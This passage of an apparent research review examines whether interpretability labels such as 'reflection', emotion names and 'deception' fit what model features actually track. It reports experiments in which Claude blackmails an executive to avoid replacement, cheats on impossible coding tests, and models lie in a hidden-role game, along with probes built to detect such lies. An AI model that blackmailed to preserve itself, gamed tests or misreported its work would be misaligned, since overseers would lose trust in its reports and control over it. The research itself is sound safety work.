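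The result assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If a language model represented "this approach has failed" in much the same way every time, an SAE could keep that direction as easily as the one for "wait". Ma and colleagues present their model as a simplified motivation for their tests, not a full account of how SAEs learn. It explains why an SAE can keep a cue and lose the rest, but experiments are needed to show whether reasoning does lack a stable direction.

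### Did they test the same features?

Ma and colleagues tested the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained. The results are in the rows for DeepSeek's Llama in the table above, where the inserted words triggered 77 and 59 per cent of the features. Ma and colleagues chose those features by Cohen's *d* against web text, whereas Galichin and colleagues used ReasonScore and then discarded 154 of 200 by hand. The two selections may overlap very little, so the injection results do not refute the labels on the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues kept.

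Those 46 features do need the test, however, because Galichin and colleagues looked for them near ten particular words. A fair crossed test of the claim would put the ten words into sentences where nobody is reconsidering anything, such as "Please wait by the entrance", and would also include passages where someone reconsiders without using any of the words. Until someone runs it, "hesitant or exploratory wording in a reasoning model's output" is a safer label than "reflection".

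### Is "wait" part of the reasoning?

Galichin and colleagues could reply that "wait" can change what a model does next, as well as being a symptom of its reasoning, because a language model takes its own output as input. Ma and colleagues accept that such wording can be part of how a model expresses reasoning. They object only to treating a feature for the wording as a feature for the process behind it.

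The word "wait" also has more than one use. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracks the probability a model gives its answer and finds that "wait" tends to appear near a sudden jump in that probability. When "wait" comes before the jump, the model typically goes on to reconsider or extend its reasoning, and when it comes after, the model typically rechecks a result. The conventional label "hesitation" could cover both uses, but a contextual label would have to distinguish them.

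Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, studied the activity just before the word "wait" in the same DeepSeek Llama model. They ranked features by how much each one raised or lowered the word's probability. When they steered with the features that raised it most, many quickly made the model produce little but "WaitWait". Some of the features that lowered it had more varied effects on a problem about prime numbers. One made the model return to its original approach, another made it repeat that it did not know, and a third made it wrap up with an answer. So some features seem to affect only the word, while others affect how the model works through the problem. However, the demonstration used a single problem. When the researchers raised each of four features on 100 other problems, none improved accuracy by more than 3 percentage points,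 and one lowered it from 81 to 61 per cent.

Models can also solve problems without the word. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that discouraging a model from writing "wait", "hmm", "maybe", "but" and a few similar expressions hardly changed its accuracy on MATH-500 and shortened its answers by about 1,000 tokens. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) reports a similar reduction in length from blocking such words outright, with acceptable performance. Galichin and colleagues, by contrast, say their ablation experiments confirmed that their ten words have a functional role.

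These findings are compatible if the words sometimes help but the model can usually do the same reasoning without them. A feature that makes a model write "wait" may then be part of the mechanism in some cases, but "reasoning" would still be the wrong label for it, because the reasoning can continue without the word.

### Features for whole passages

Part of the problem may be that an ordinary SAE processes one token at a time. Changing one's mind usually takes at least a sentence, whereas "wait" is a single token. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) therefore gives each step of a solution its own set of features. These features predicted whether a step was correct at least 10 per cent more accurately than always guessing the most common answer. Features from single tokens did not predict most properties of a step.

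In September, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, extended the idea to ordinary text with chunk-level SAEs. A chunk is a run of 32 to 512 tokens. Write μ_A for the model's average activity over chunk *A*, μ_B for the average over the chunk next to it, and g(μ) for the SAE's output. Leaving aside a term that revives unused features, two of their SAEs minimise these errors:

Mean-Chunk: ‖g(μ_A) − μ_A‖²

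Cross-Chunk: ½‖g(μ_A) − μ_B‖² + ½‖g(μ_B) − μ_A‖²

Both keep only the strongest activations, an average of 128 out of 65,536 per chunk, instead of using a penalty. Mean-Chunk reconstructs its own input, so it can still use any information about wording that remains after averaging. Cross-Chunk has to predict the neighbouring chunk, which the model processes separately, so a shared subject helps it more than a peculiar phrase does. A third version, Joint-Chunk, combines the two aims.

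Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 features at random from each SAE. They counted a feature as high-level if at least six of ten strongly activating passages shared a meaning or function and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain them. They found that 34.8 per cent of Mean-Chunk's features were high-level, compared with 17.2 per cent for a standard token-level SAE. The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash classified the features without being told which SAE each came from. This makes the comparison fairer, but the model was given only passages that activated the feature, so it could miss a surface rule, as the labelling model missed "coff" in the coffee feature.

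Their reasoning test is better because it varies the reasoning pattern and the cue words separately. Another DeepSeek model wrote passages containing one of five patterns, such as planning or backtracking, which here means revising an earlier choice after an obstacle or new information. It then rewrote each passage twice, once keeping the pattern but removing the cue words, and once keeping cue words but removing the pattern. For each pattern and SAE, the researchers fixed one feature and a detection threshold in advance, allowing false alarms on up to 5 per cent of unrelated documents. On backtracking without cue words, Mean-Chunk's feature detected 66 per cent of the passages, while the features from both token-level SAEs detected under 5 per cent, no better than the allowed false-alarm rate.

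The gap probably exaggerates the difference between the methods, because the rewriting removed words that had activated the token-level features but did not target the triggers of the chunk-level features in the same way. On the original passages, one of the token-level SAEs had the best overall detection rate.

Wang and colleagues also averaged two rates over all five patterns: how often a feature detected the pattern without cue words, and how often it correctly ignored cue words when the pattern was absent. The token-level SAEs scored 46.6 and 25.9 per cent, and three settings of Joint-Chunk scored between 59.2 and 64.0. A feature that never responded would score 50, so Joint-Chunk is a real improvement but still makes many mistakes.

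Even so, Mean-Chunk's backtracking feature has better support for a contextual label than any feature chosen by contrast alone. The label should describe the text, for example "someone gives up a plan after an obstacle", because the model was only reading passages written for the test. The test doesn't show whether the feature is also active when a model gives up its own approach to a problem. Researchers could study this by recording the feature while a reasoning model works with "wait" and similar words blocked, and comparing the points where the model changes course with those where it carries on.

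## Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Emotions have familiar cues too, such as the smiles that activate CLIP's happiness neuron, but a writer can convey fear without using the word "afraid". *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, April 2026) is the most developed attempt to show that a label captures more than the presence of particular words. It reports directions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 171 emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless", and calls them emotion vectors.

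The researchers picked a word and then built a vector for it, whereas SAE features are found first and labelled afterwards. This meant that no labelling model had to infer what a set of passages had in common, but a vector may still represent something other than what its word means.

### From stories to vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write 205,200 one-paragraph stories, 12 for each combination of an emotion and one of 100 topics, such as finding a grandmother's engagement ring in a pawn shop. They told Claude never to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym, and to convey the emotion through details such as actions, bodily sensations and dialogue.

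They then ran the model on the stories and averaged its activity in each one from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. Write *a*ₑ for the average over all 1,200 stories about emotion *e*, and *m* for the average over all the emotions. The first version of the vector is:

vₑ = aₑ − m

Subtracting *m* removes whatever all the stories share. Because every emotion has the same topics, pawn shops largely cancel out as well. Next, the researchers recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the directions along which it varied most, *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, taking enough of them to account for half of the variation. They removed these from each vector:

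v′ₑ = vₑ − (vₑ · p₁)p₁ − … − (vₑ · pₖ)pₖ

Each term in brackets measures how far the vector points along one of the neutral directions. These steps cannot remove content that Claude includes only in its stories about one emotion. For example, if frightened characters always have racing hearts, the "afraid" vector will partly be a vector for racing hearts.

The finished vectors are arranged much like human emotions in psychological studies. The direction along which they differ most correlates with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.81, and the next correlates with ratings of intensity at 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues treat this only as a sanity check, since they would expect a much simpler model to produce something similar.

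They seem to be right, because Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, recovered most of the arrangement by repeating the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model without any training as an assistant. But Hollowell also repeated it without running the model, by averaging the fixed starting numbers for the tokens in each story. On a scale where 1 means identical, the resulting pattern of similarities between emotions scored 0.88 against the pattern two-thirds of the way through the model. Most of the arrangement therefore follows from which words the stories contain, regardless of their order, so it is little evidence for more than surface meaning.

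### Five tests

The tests on new text are much more informative. In the simplest, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote twelve messages that suggest an emotion without naming it. In one, a user whose dog of fourteen years died that morning doesn't know what to do with the dog's things. They measured how active the vectors were at the colon after "Assistant", just before the model's reply, and the most active ones generally fitted the intended emotion. This rules out a vector that responds only to the emotion's name, but not one that responds to sad subjects such as dead pets.

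Measuring at the colon also complicates interpretation, because activity there mostly reflects the upcoming reply. In another experiment, activations at the colon correlated with those during the reply at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for activations at the end of the user's message. All twelve messages activated the "loving" vector, presumably because Claude was about to reply kindly.

The next test changes only the dose in a user's message, "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". (Tylenol is a brand of paracetamol, which is dangerous in large amounts.) Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* reports that as the dose becomes life-threatening, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less active. The subject and vocabulary stay the same, so they can't explain this. This prompt alone doesn't rule out that the "afraid" vector becomes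 more active with any large number, but a prompt where a larger number is good news would.

In a variant of this prompt, the user says "I feel really great right now" and asks for more Tylenol. The "terrified" vector still becomes more active when the dose goes from 1,000 to 8,000 mg, though the user is conveying relief. The contextual label "someone is conveying terror" would therefore be wrong. "A situation that calls for alarm" and "an alarmed reply is coming" both fit better.

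The third test compared users who say they feel an emotion with users who say they don't. In later layers, the vector is strongly active when the user affirms the emotion and close to zero when the user denies it, so those layers are not just registering the emotion word. But "not" conventionally cancels what follows it in English, and a model could apply that rule without tracking what the speaker is conveying. A harder test would include a man who snaps "I'm not angry", because he conveys the anger he denies.

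Sofroniew and colleagues studied a similar case when they looked for emotions that people hide. They built new vectors from dialogues in which a character feels one emotion and displays another. In one dialogue, Cameron is desperate about a missed promotion but calmly tells a colleague that these things work out. The new "anger" vector responded to people saying "I am not angry" or "it's okay" when they might well be angry. When the researchers steered with the new "fear" vector, a character whose life was in danger replied, "I'm not afraid of anything."

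The researchers call these emotion deflection vectors, and they have little in common with the story-based vectors for the same emotions. But the words that the anger deflection vector promotes most are about anger, so an automatic labelling method that relied on those words could easily label the vector "anger", when "denying anger" would be much more accurate.

In the fourth test, a user who has been married for ten years says that things have been either "really good" or "really hard" lately, then describes a big anniversary party in the same words. In later layers, the "happy" vector's activation still differs during the party sentence, so the words of that sentence can't fully explain it. The layers might be copying the pleasantness of "good" forward, but the Tylenol variant makes this less likely as a general explanation, because the digits 1 and 8 have no pleasantness to copy.

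In the last test, one person has one emotion, another person has a different one, and another sentence mentions both. When the text returns to the first person, the vector for that person's emotion becomes active again and the vector for the other person's stays low. A general mood left over from the earlier sentence would have activated both. But the text states each emotion outright, so the model could be retrieving the word that goes with each person. A stricter test would show the emotions only through what the two people do.

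Another gap, which Zare (2026) points out in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, is that nobody has systematically tested whether the vectors stay the same when a text is rephrased without changing its meaning. Researchers have run such tests on representations of truth. If a label describes more than surface meaning, its vector ought to pass this kind of test.

### Which layer and which token?

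The researchers made a separate set of vectors for each layer, and the same text can give opposite results at different depths:

| What differs between the texts | Where the researchers measured | Early layers | Later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Feeling" or "not feeling" an emotion | the emotion word | active in both | active only without "not" |
| A marriage going well or badly | "good" or "hard" | largest difference | smaller difference |
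| A marriage going well or badly | the shared party sentence | hardly any difference | clear difference |
| Which of two people the text mentions again | the second mention | that person's emotion is weak | that person's emotion is strong |

Early layers represent the ordinary associations of each word. Later layers combine the word with the preceding text and represent the emotion relevant to the upcoming text. A "happy" vector from an early layer could therefore be labelled "pleasant words", while one from a later layer should be labelled something like "a happy passage is under way or about to begin". The label "happy" alone does not distinguish between the two.

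The label also has to name a token position. In one part of the model, the marriage prompts differ most at the words "good" and "hard", while in another they differ least at those words. The colon before a reply relates more to the Assistant than to the user. At the digit in the Tylenol prompt, the model hasn't reached the name of the drug, so it can't yet have represented an overdose.

A label should also state whose emotion it refers to. Sofroniew and colleagues extracted two sets of vectors from dialogues in which the speakers have different emotions, one set for the current speaker's emotion and one for the other speaker's. The two sets are nearly at right angles to each other. Steering with the current speaker's "afraid" vector makes Claude plead for help, whereas steering with the other speaker's makes it say "You're safe." The same distinction appears in conversations between two people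 with generic names, so neither set is specific to the Assistant.

The right depth to look at can also differ between models. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction of pleasantness in two small open models. In Apertus-8B it was almost undetectable in the first half of the network but clear by layer 21 of 32. In Gemma 4 E4B it was clearest at layer 16 of 42, then faded. They used only nine stories per emotion, and the information may have moved to another direction instead of disappearing. Even so, someone who looked only two-thirds of the way through both models would have got the wrong impression of Gemma.

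### What steering changes

To test whether the vectors affect Claude's choices, Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, ranging from working with a human as genuine partners to planning a terrorist attack. They used the choices to give each activity an Elo score, like those used to rate chess players. Activities whose descriptions activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71).

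The researchers then steered the model with an emotion vector while it processed the descriptions of half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that had won half of its comparisons with another would win about 77 per cent of them with "blissful" steering and about 15 per cent with "hostile" steering. Across 35 vectors, those that correlated most strongly with Claude's preferences also tended to change them most.

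Some of this effect may come from Claude misunderstanding the activities. The researchers had Claude describe activities under the same kind of steering. With "blissful" at a strength of 0.3, Claude called defrauding elderly people "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it no longer mentioned fraud and instead described brightening someone's day. The preference experiment used 0.5, so Claude may sometimes have been choosing a pleasant activity different from the one offered.

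The experiments on misaligned behaviour used much weaker steering. In one, Claude plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced by another AI system and discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the finished model was too likely to recognise the situation as a test. Without steering, this version blackmailed the executive 22 per cent of the time. Adding "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 72 per cent, and subtracting "calm" raised it to 66 per cent. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" reduced it to zero.

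In another experiment, Claude had to write code for tests that no honest solution could pass. Its rate of cheating rose from about 5 to 70 per cent as the researchers went from subtracting the "desperate" vector to adding it. When they did the same with the "calm" vector, the rate fell from about 65 to 10 per cent.

These results are good evidence that the vectors causally influence the behaviour. They also count against a vaguer label such as "unpleasant", since both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail. But *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) proposes another interpretation that would explain the results equally well. The "desperate" vector may represent a situation in which someone is running out of options, and it would match the emotion only because people describe such situations in emotional language.

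The shared topics partly guard against this, because Claude wrote both calm and desperate stories about the same eviction notice. But Claude could still add circumstances to each story. In a published "desperate" story about the ring in the pawn shop, the man's rent cheque has bounced, his phone is cut off and the shop is his "last option". Such stories combine the emotion with the situation, and averaging over many of them won't separate the two.

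Peiris also notes that Claude's text sometimes stayed calm as it cheated, even while the researchers were adding the "desperate" vector. Anthropic takes the same transcripts as a sign that a representation of an emotion can influence behaviour without showing in the text. The transcripts fit either explanation. Peiris's argument about a later model is weaker. That model's "satisfied" vector became more active as it presented an incorrect proof, which Peiris considers anomalous for a representation of emotion, but people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong.

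A crossed test would compare someone who has run out of options but is at peace with it with someone who has plenty of options but is desperate for praise. If the vector were active only for the second person, "desperate" would be the better label.

### A probe that passed its tests

The story-based vectors track the emotion that matters at a particular point in the text. Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a representation of a speaker's emotion that persists even when the speaker is talking about something else. They generated five kinds of dialogue, each with an introduction describing a character's emotional state, and trained a probe to identify the emotion from the model's activity while the character was speaking. They tested the probe on the 10 per cent of dialogues held out from training. Guessing among the 15 emotions would be right 6.7 per cent of the time.

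| How the emotion appears in the dialogue | Probe correct (%) |
|---|---|
| The character expresses it naturally | 71.3 |
| The character hides it | 76.0 |
| The character discusses a neutral topic | 38.6 |
| The character writes a story | 76.0 |
| The character discusses other people | 82.6 |

When the researchers ran the probe on a large collection of natural documents, the passages that activated it most had little recognisable emotional content, and even those activations were weak. They concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. The dialogues kept out of training had the same quirks, so good results on them are weak evidence for the label "the speaker's emotional state".

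The table also shows that the probe did better when characters were discussing other people than when they were expressing the emotion themselves, which is odd for a detector of emotion. The model had already processed an introduction describing each character's state, so the probe may have been picking up traces of that description. Claude could still have a lasting representation that this probe cannot detect, or it may look back at the earlier text whenever it needs the information.

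### Sweaty palms and slack jaws

Claude couldn't name the emotions in its stories, so it often used stock signs instead. Sofroniew and colleagues published five stories for each of twelve emotions. Two of the five nervous characters wipe their palms on their jeans, and so do a guilty one and a desperate one. Four of the five surprised characters have a slack jaw or an open mouth. These signs work much like attributes in painting. Readers recognise surprise from an open mouth, as they recognise Saint Peter from his keys, even though people's mouths often stay closed when they are surprised.

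The same conventions appeared under steering. When the researchers added the "angry" vector and had Claude complete the sentence "He feels", Claude described a man with clenched fists, bared teeth and lines radiating from his head, as in a comic. Without steering, Claude also described an imaginary picture, of a slumped man gripping his hair, so the vector didn't cause Claude to describe a picture. But it may have supplied the conventional details of anger.

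Hollowell found the clearest sign of the problem in Gemma, after running its vectors over 47,274 natural documents. The top 20 passages for each of sixteen fear-related vectors contained only 72 distinct peaks of activity, out of a possible 320. "Frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 passages. Hollowell concludes that at these extremes the fear vectors behave like a "single racing-heart detector". They are clearly not detectors for the emotion words, since across all 171 emotions, 148 of the top documents contained the vector's own word, but the peak fell on that word in only nine of them.

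This weakens the case for 171 distinct labels more than the case for a general fear label. In Claude, the Tylenol prompt activates the "afraid" vector without mentioning racing hearts or sweaty palms, so the vector must respond to more than stock signs of fear. But this result, like the others on negation and context, still needs replication outside Anthropic. Hollowell tested the twelve unnamed emotions on Gemma, measuring at the end of the user's message, and the intended vector was never the most active. After a correction for the vectors' different baselines, it was among the top 15 every time. However, Hollowell chose the correction after seeing the first result and regards the corrected result only as a clue.

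The choice of model to write the stories also matters. In both models that van der Ben and colleagues studied, the match with human ratings of emotional intensity exceeded 0.4 when Gemma wrote the stories but never rose above 0.21 when Apertus did. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that their vectors "may be biased toward stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion". Stories by human writers would show how much of any bias comes from Claude, although human fiction also contains many stereotypical expressions of emotion, such as sweaty palms.

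### What "functional emotions" means

Sofroniew and colleagues describe Claude as having "functional emotions", meaning that it behaves in some ways like a person under the influence of an emotion, and that its representations of emotion concepts help to cause this behaviour. They do not claim that Claude feels anything. They also note that human emotions tend to persist and belong to one person, whereas the vectors follow the text from moment to moment and apply equally to Claude, the user and characters in a story.

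The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that even this term goes too far. They say that an emotion reorganises how a person processes the world, as when fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions, and that nothing comparable happens in Claude. They also say that a consistent vector for fear is more like a learned meaning than an emotion, since fear in the human brain varies widely between people and occasions. Researchers could check the claim about attention, because what a model's attention heads pick out depends on the model's activity and might well change under steering.

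The disagreement is mostly about the word "emotion". Goldenberg and Gross accept that the vectors may be "abstract semantic representations of emotional concepts", which is close to how Sofroniew and colleagues describe them. Both descriptions support a label such as "the concept of fear, as it applies to the present speaker" for a later-layer vector, but not "Claude is afraid".

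## Features labelled "deception"

A feature labelled "deception" could respond to at least five things: words such as "lie", deception as a subject, false statements, role-play, or the model itself trying to mislead by asserting something it represents as false. Someone who sees the feature active may well think the model is lying, although they would not read the label "Golden Gate Bridge" as a description of the model. The table shows which of these five kinds of feature would be active in five situations.

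| What the model writes | The word "lie" | Deception as a subject | A false statement | Role-play | The model misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A definition of "lie" for a language learner | active | active | – | – | – |
| A summary of how Iago turns Othello against his wife | – | active | – | – | – |
| The wrong date for a battle, by mistake | – | – | active | – | – |
| A medieval physician's theory of the plague, at a user's request | – | – | active | active | – |
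| "All the tests passed", after it has recorded three failures | – | – | active | – | active |

Safety monitoring needs the contextual claim in the last column. Most of the contextual labels discussed so far concerned what somebody conveys in a text that the model reads. Here the model is the speaker, so the label also implies something about what the model represents as true and why it says otherwise. The sentence about the tests doesn't mention deception, so a feature for the word or the subject would miss it.

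### The features of 2024

Templeton and colleagues, who reported the Golden Gate Bridge feature, also described features in Claude 3 Sonnet for lying, deception, secrecy and power-seeking. They warned against inferring too much from these features, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and lying are different things. A feature for deception is unsurprising in a model trained on novels and news reports, which often describe people deceiving each other.

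Steering doesn't remove the ambiguity in the label. *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* explains that amplifying a feature that is active when Claude reads a scam email can make Claude write one. The feature evidently affects what Claude writes, but a user who receives the email in a steering experiment knows it is a scam, so Claude has not deceived that user.

### Lying in a party game

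DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, looked at such features while models lied. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to hidden factions. The model receives a transcript of the game so far and learns that it is the Fascist Leader, who wins if the other players elect it president. The other players ask it outright which side it is on. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them. All 38 models lied at least once, although the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30.

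The researchers then used public SAEs for a Gemma model to check features whose automatic labels related to deception. "Deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. Only "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active, and it may have been responding to the game, where every player has a secret role. A test to separate lying from the game's secrecy would include a Liberal who truthfully claims to be a Liberal in the same game.

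They also steered Llama 3.3 70B in a version of the game with snails and slugs instead of Liberals and Fascists. They tried over 100 features, and suppressing the ones labelled as deception did not stop the model from claiming to be a Snail when it was the Slug leader. Their steering tool did work on other subjects. For example, a feature for bananas could stop the model from mentioning bananas. Suppressing three features together did occasionally prevent the lie, but the model became barely coherent. Raising the feature labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" to its maximum could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise told the truth.

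The steering results alone are weak evidence against the labels, since other features can compensate for a suppressed one. Together with the inactive features in Gemma, they make it unlikely that these labels identify a model's own lies. But the experiment is small, and its prompt begins with an instruction to play "ruthlessly to win". DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction rules out conclusions about spontaneous deception.

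They had more success with unlabelled SAE activity on 149 prompts about insider trading, where the patterns differed clearly between what they call deceptive and compliant replies. However, they were comparing replies that made the trade with replies that refused, and the features that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Securities market regulation". The difference may therefore be one of subject matter, and it is weak evidence about deception.

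### Lie detectors and role-play

Other researchers avoid automatic labels by training probes on honest and dishonest replies. A linear probe reads one direction in the model's activity, so it counts as a feature here, and "lie detector" is its label. What it detects depends on its training examples. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains on a part of the Liars' Bench dataset in which a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This excludes honest mistakes, but it also means that the model is following instructions whenever it lies.

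von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a conspiracy theorist. They defined a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half from the ordinary assistant and half from the characters.

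The first test kept each answer with the prompt that had produced it. A probe could pass by detecting the character's prompt, because every false answer followed one. To prevent this, the second test put both the true and the false answers after the character's prompt. A third test separated truth from obedience. The model was told to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, and the probe was used to compare "(13)", which is right but breaks the rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

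The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each score is the chance that the probe rates a random true answer as more honest than a random false one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| What the probe was trained on | Separate prompts | Same character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The same facts after orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
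| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false statements, some of them under orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

In the last column, the probe trained on replies to the same prompt preferred the wrong answer in about 97 per cent of pairs. "Follows instructions" would describe what it detects there better than "honest". The probe in the second row had learned from identical facts preceded by different instructions, so its poor results when both answers followed the same prompt are not surprising.

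The researchers trained the probe in the bottom row themselves, on examples that set truth against obedience, so its perfect score in the last column is expected. Its 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, because its training data included none. Other cues probably remain, since on Gemma 4 the "Did you lie?" probe passed the obedience test and two similar ones almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

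Even a perfect score would support only the label "contradicts what the assistant normally says". Von Klinski and colleagues say their role-played falsehoods are not clear examples of deception, but count them because users would read the same false content either way.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares lies that Llama 3.1 70B told on instruction with lies it told because the scenario gave it an incentive. The directions for the two kinds of lie had a similarity of 0.52 for made-up information and 0.44 for omissions, where chance would give about 0.01. A probe trained on spontaneous lies correctly classified 98 per cent of the instructed examples, while probes trained on instructed lies correctly classified at most 89 per cent of the spontaneous ones. The two kinds of lie therefore have something in common, but a probe trained only on instructed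 lies can miss some of the spontaneous lies that matter in practice.

Luikham also steered against deception in scenarios where the model had made something up. Steering with the direction derived from instructed lies made 97 per cent of the replies honest, and the direction derived from spontaneous lies made 86 per cent honest (apparently 28 and 25 out of 29). Random directions of the same strength made 35 per cent honest on average. Without this control, about a third of the replies could have been mistaken for evidence for the label, even though any disturbance would have changed them.

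### Suppressing "deception" and claiming experience

The most disputed use of these labels concerns consciousness. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on "any focus itself" and keep feeding its output back into its input. Then they asked whether it was subjectively conscious and told it to answer honestly. Meanwhile, they steered SAE features with labels such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty", "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". The model said it was conscious in 96 per cent of 50 trials when they suppressed two to four of these features together, and in 16 per cent when they amplified them.

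Berg and colleagues argue that if the model's claims of experience were role-play, amplifying the role-play features should have produced more of those claims. Taken at face value, they write, the result implies that models may be "roleplaying their denials of experience". They do not conclude that the model is conscious. DeLeeuw and colleagues steered a feature labelled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" in the same model, using SAE features from the same company, and the model went on lying about being a Snail. Futurism's *I'm Sorry, Dave* therefore overstates what Berg and colleagues did when it describes their experiment as suppressing a model's "ability to lie or roleplay".

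The conclusion depends on what the features represent:

| What the features represent | What suppressing them does | What the extra claims of experience would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The model asserting what it represents as false | makes it more candid | its usual denials are insincere |
| Playing a part | makes it drop the assistant's standard disclaimers | the denials are part of a role, but the claims need not be true |
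| Pretence and artificiality as subjects | makes it less likely to mention machines and illusions | nothing about sincerity |

Some of the published replies fit the last row. With the features amplified, the model called itself a machine "designed to maintain the illusion of awareness" and described its words as "a fabrication of awareness". Amplifying a feature for the topic of pretence could easily produce such sentences.

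As one check, Berg and colleagues applied the same steering to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model was truthful on 44 per cent of the questions with the features suppressed and 20 per cent with them amplified, and suppression did better in 28 of 29 categories. They suggest that the features may represent honesty in general. But a model can repeat a misconception without trying to mislead anyone, so the result is equally consistent with a feature for false statements. Part of the gap could also come from amplification making the answers worse.

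Berg and colleagues also checked whether suppression merely undoes safety training, which teaches many models to deny being conscious. The steering changed almost nothing on violent, sexual and self-harm prompts. This is evidence against a general undoing of safety training, though they accept that a partial one remains possible. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values* (2026) gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. Removing the direction that safety training uses to mark unsafe replies raised a model's rating of its own mind from 2.17 to 4.77 out of 10, and its rating for technological artefacts from 1.88 to 3.66. Greater honesty about itself would not explain why the model also attributed more of a mind to machines generally. According to *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026), safety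 training leads models to represent attributing minds to non-humans as unsafe.

Berg and colleagues also repeated the steering without the instruction to focus on focus, and the model never claimed experience. If suppressing the features made the model admit what it usually hides, a plain question should have been enough to get the same claims. They could reply that there is nothing to admit until the model attends to itself. A more ordinary explanation is that the instruction sets a meditative style, which the model continues. Getting the model to write about consciousness first did not produce these claims, so the subject alone can't explain them.

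These controls vary the prompt and the question. Steering random features would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a model was asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. It always said no without steering, but answered yes up to 16 per cent of the time with steering. That effect is far too small to explain the 96 per cent figure, and would not explain why suppression and amplification had opposite results.

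Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether models are insincere when they deny being conscious. They trained truth classifiers on questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. Some copies of each question included an instruction to always answer yes or always answer no, so the classifiers could not rely on the reply the model was about to give. They then put about 50 questions on consciousness to models with up to 70 billion parameters. The models said that humans are conscious and that they themselves are not, and the classifiers gave no clear sign that the denials were untruthful.

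This weakens the first reading in the table but does not refute Berg and colleagues, because Kaiser and Enderby did not use the instruction to focus on focus. Kaiser and Enderby's classifiers might also detect what texts usually say about language models. If so, the classifiers' output would match the denials whatever else the model represented.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, doubts that a model's claims or denials of experience are evidence about whether it has any. A model could claim experience by imitating how people write about themselves, without representing this as a performance, so the deception features would have nothing to detect. Berg and colleagues list the same possibility among their limitations. Šekrst also traced where denials come from in OLMo 2, a small open model. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs over 2,000 times per billion tokens in the dialogues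 used to train it as an assistant, but about 0.28 times per billion in the much larger body of text it was trained on first. The finished model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies, but when told to ignore its guidelines, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25. Šekrst concludes that trained denials are no better evidence than trained claims.

### What intention could amount to

If training makes a model recite a denial, the denial may be false without being a lie. Whether a model can intend anything is controversial. Dung and Thormann (2026) use "inflationists" for people who think mental states play a key role in explaining what language models do. Even without settling whether models have intentions, researchers can make progress by finding out what a false statement depends on.

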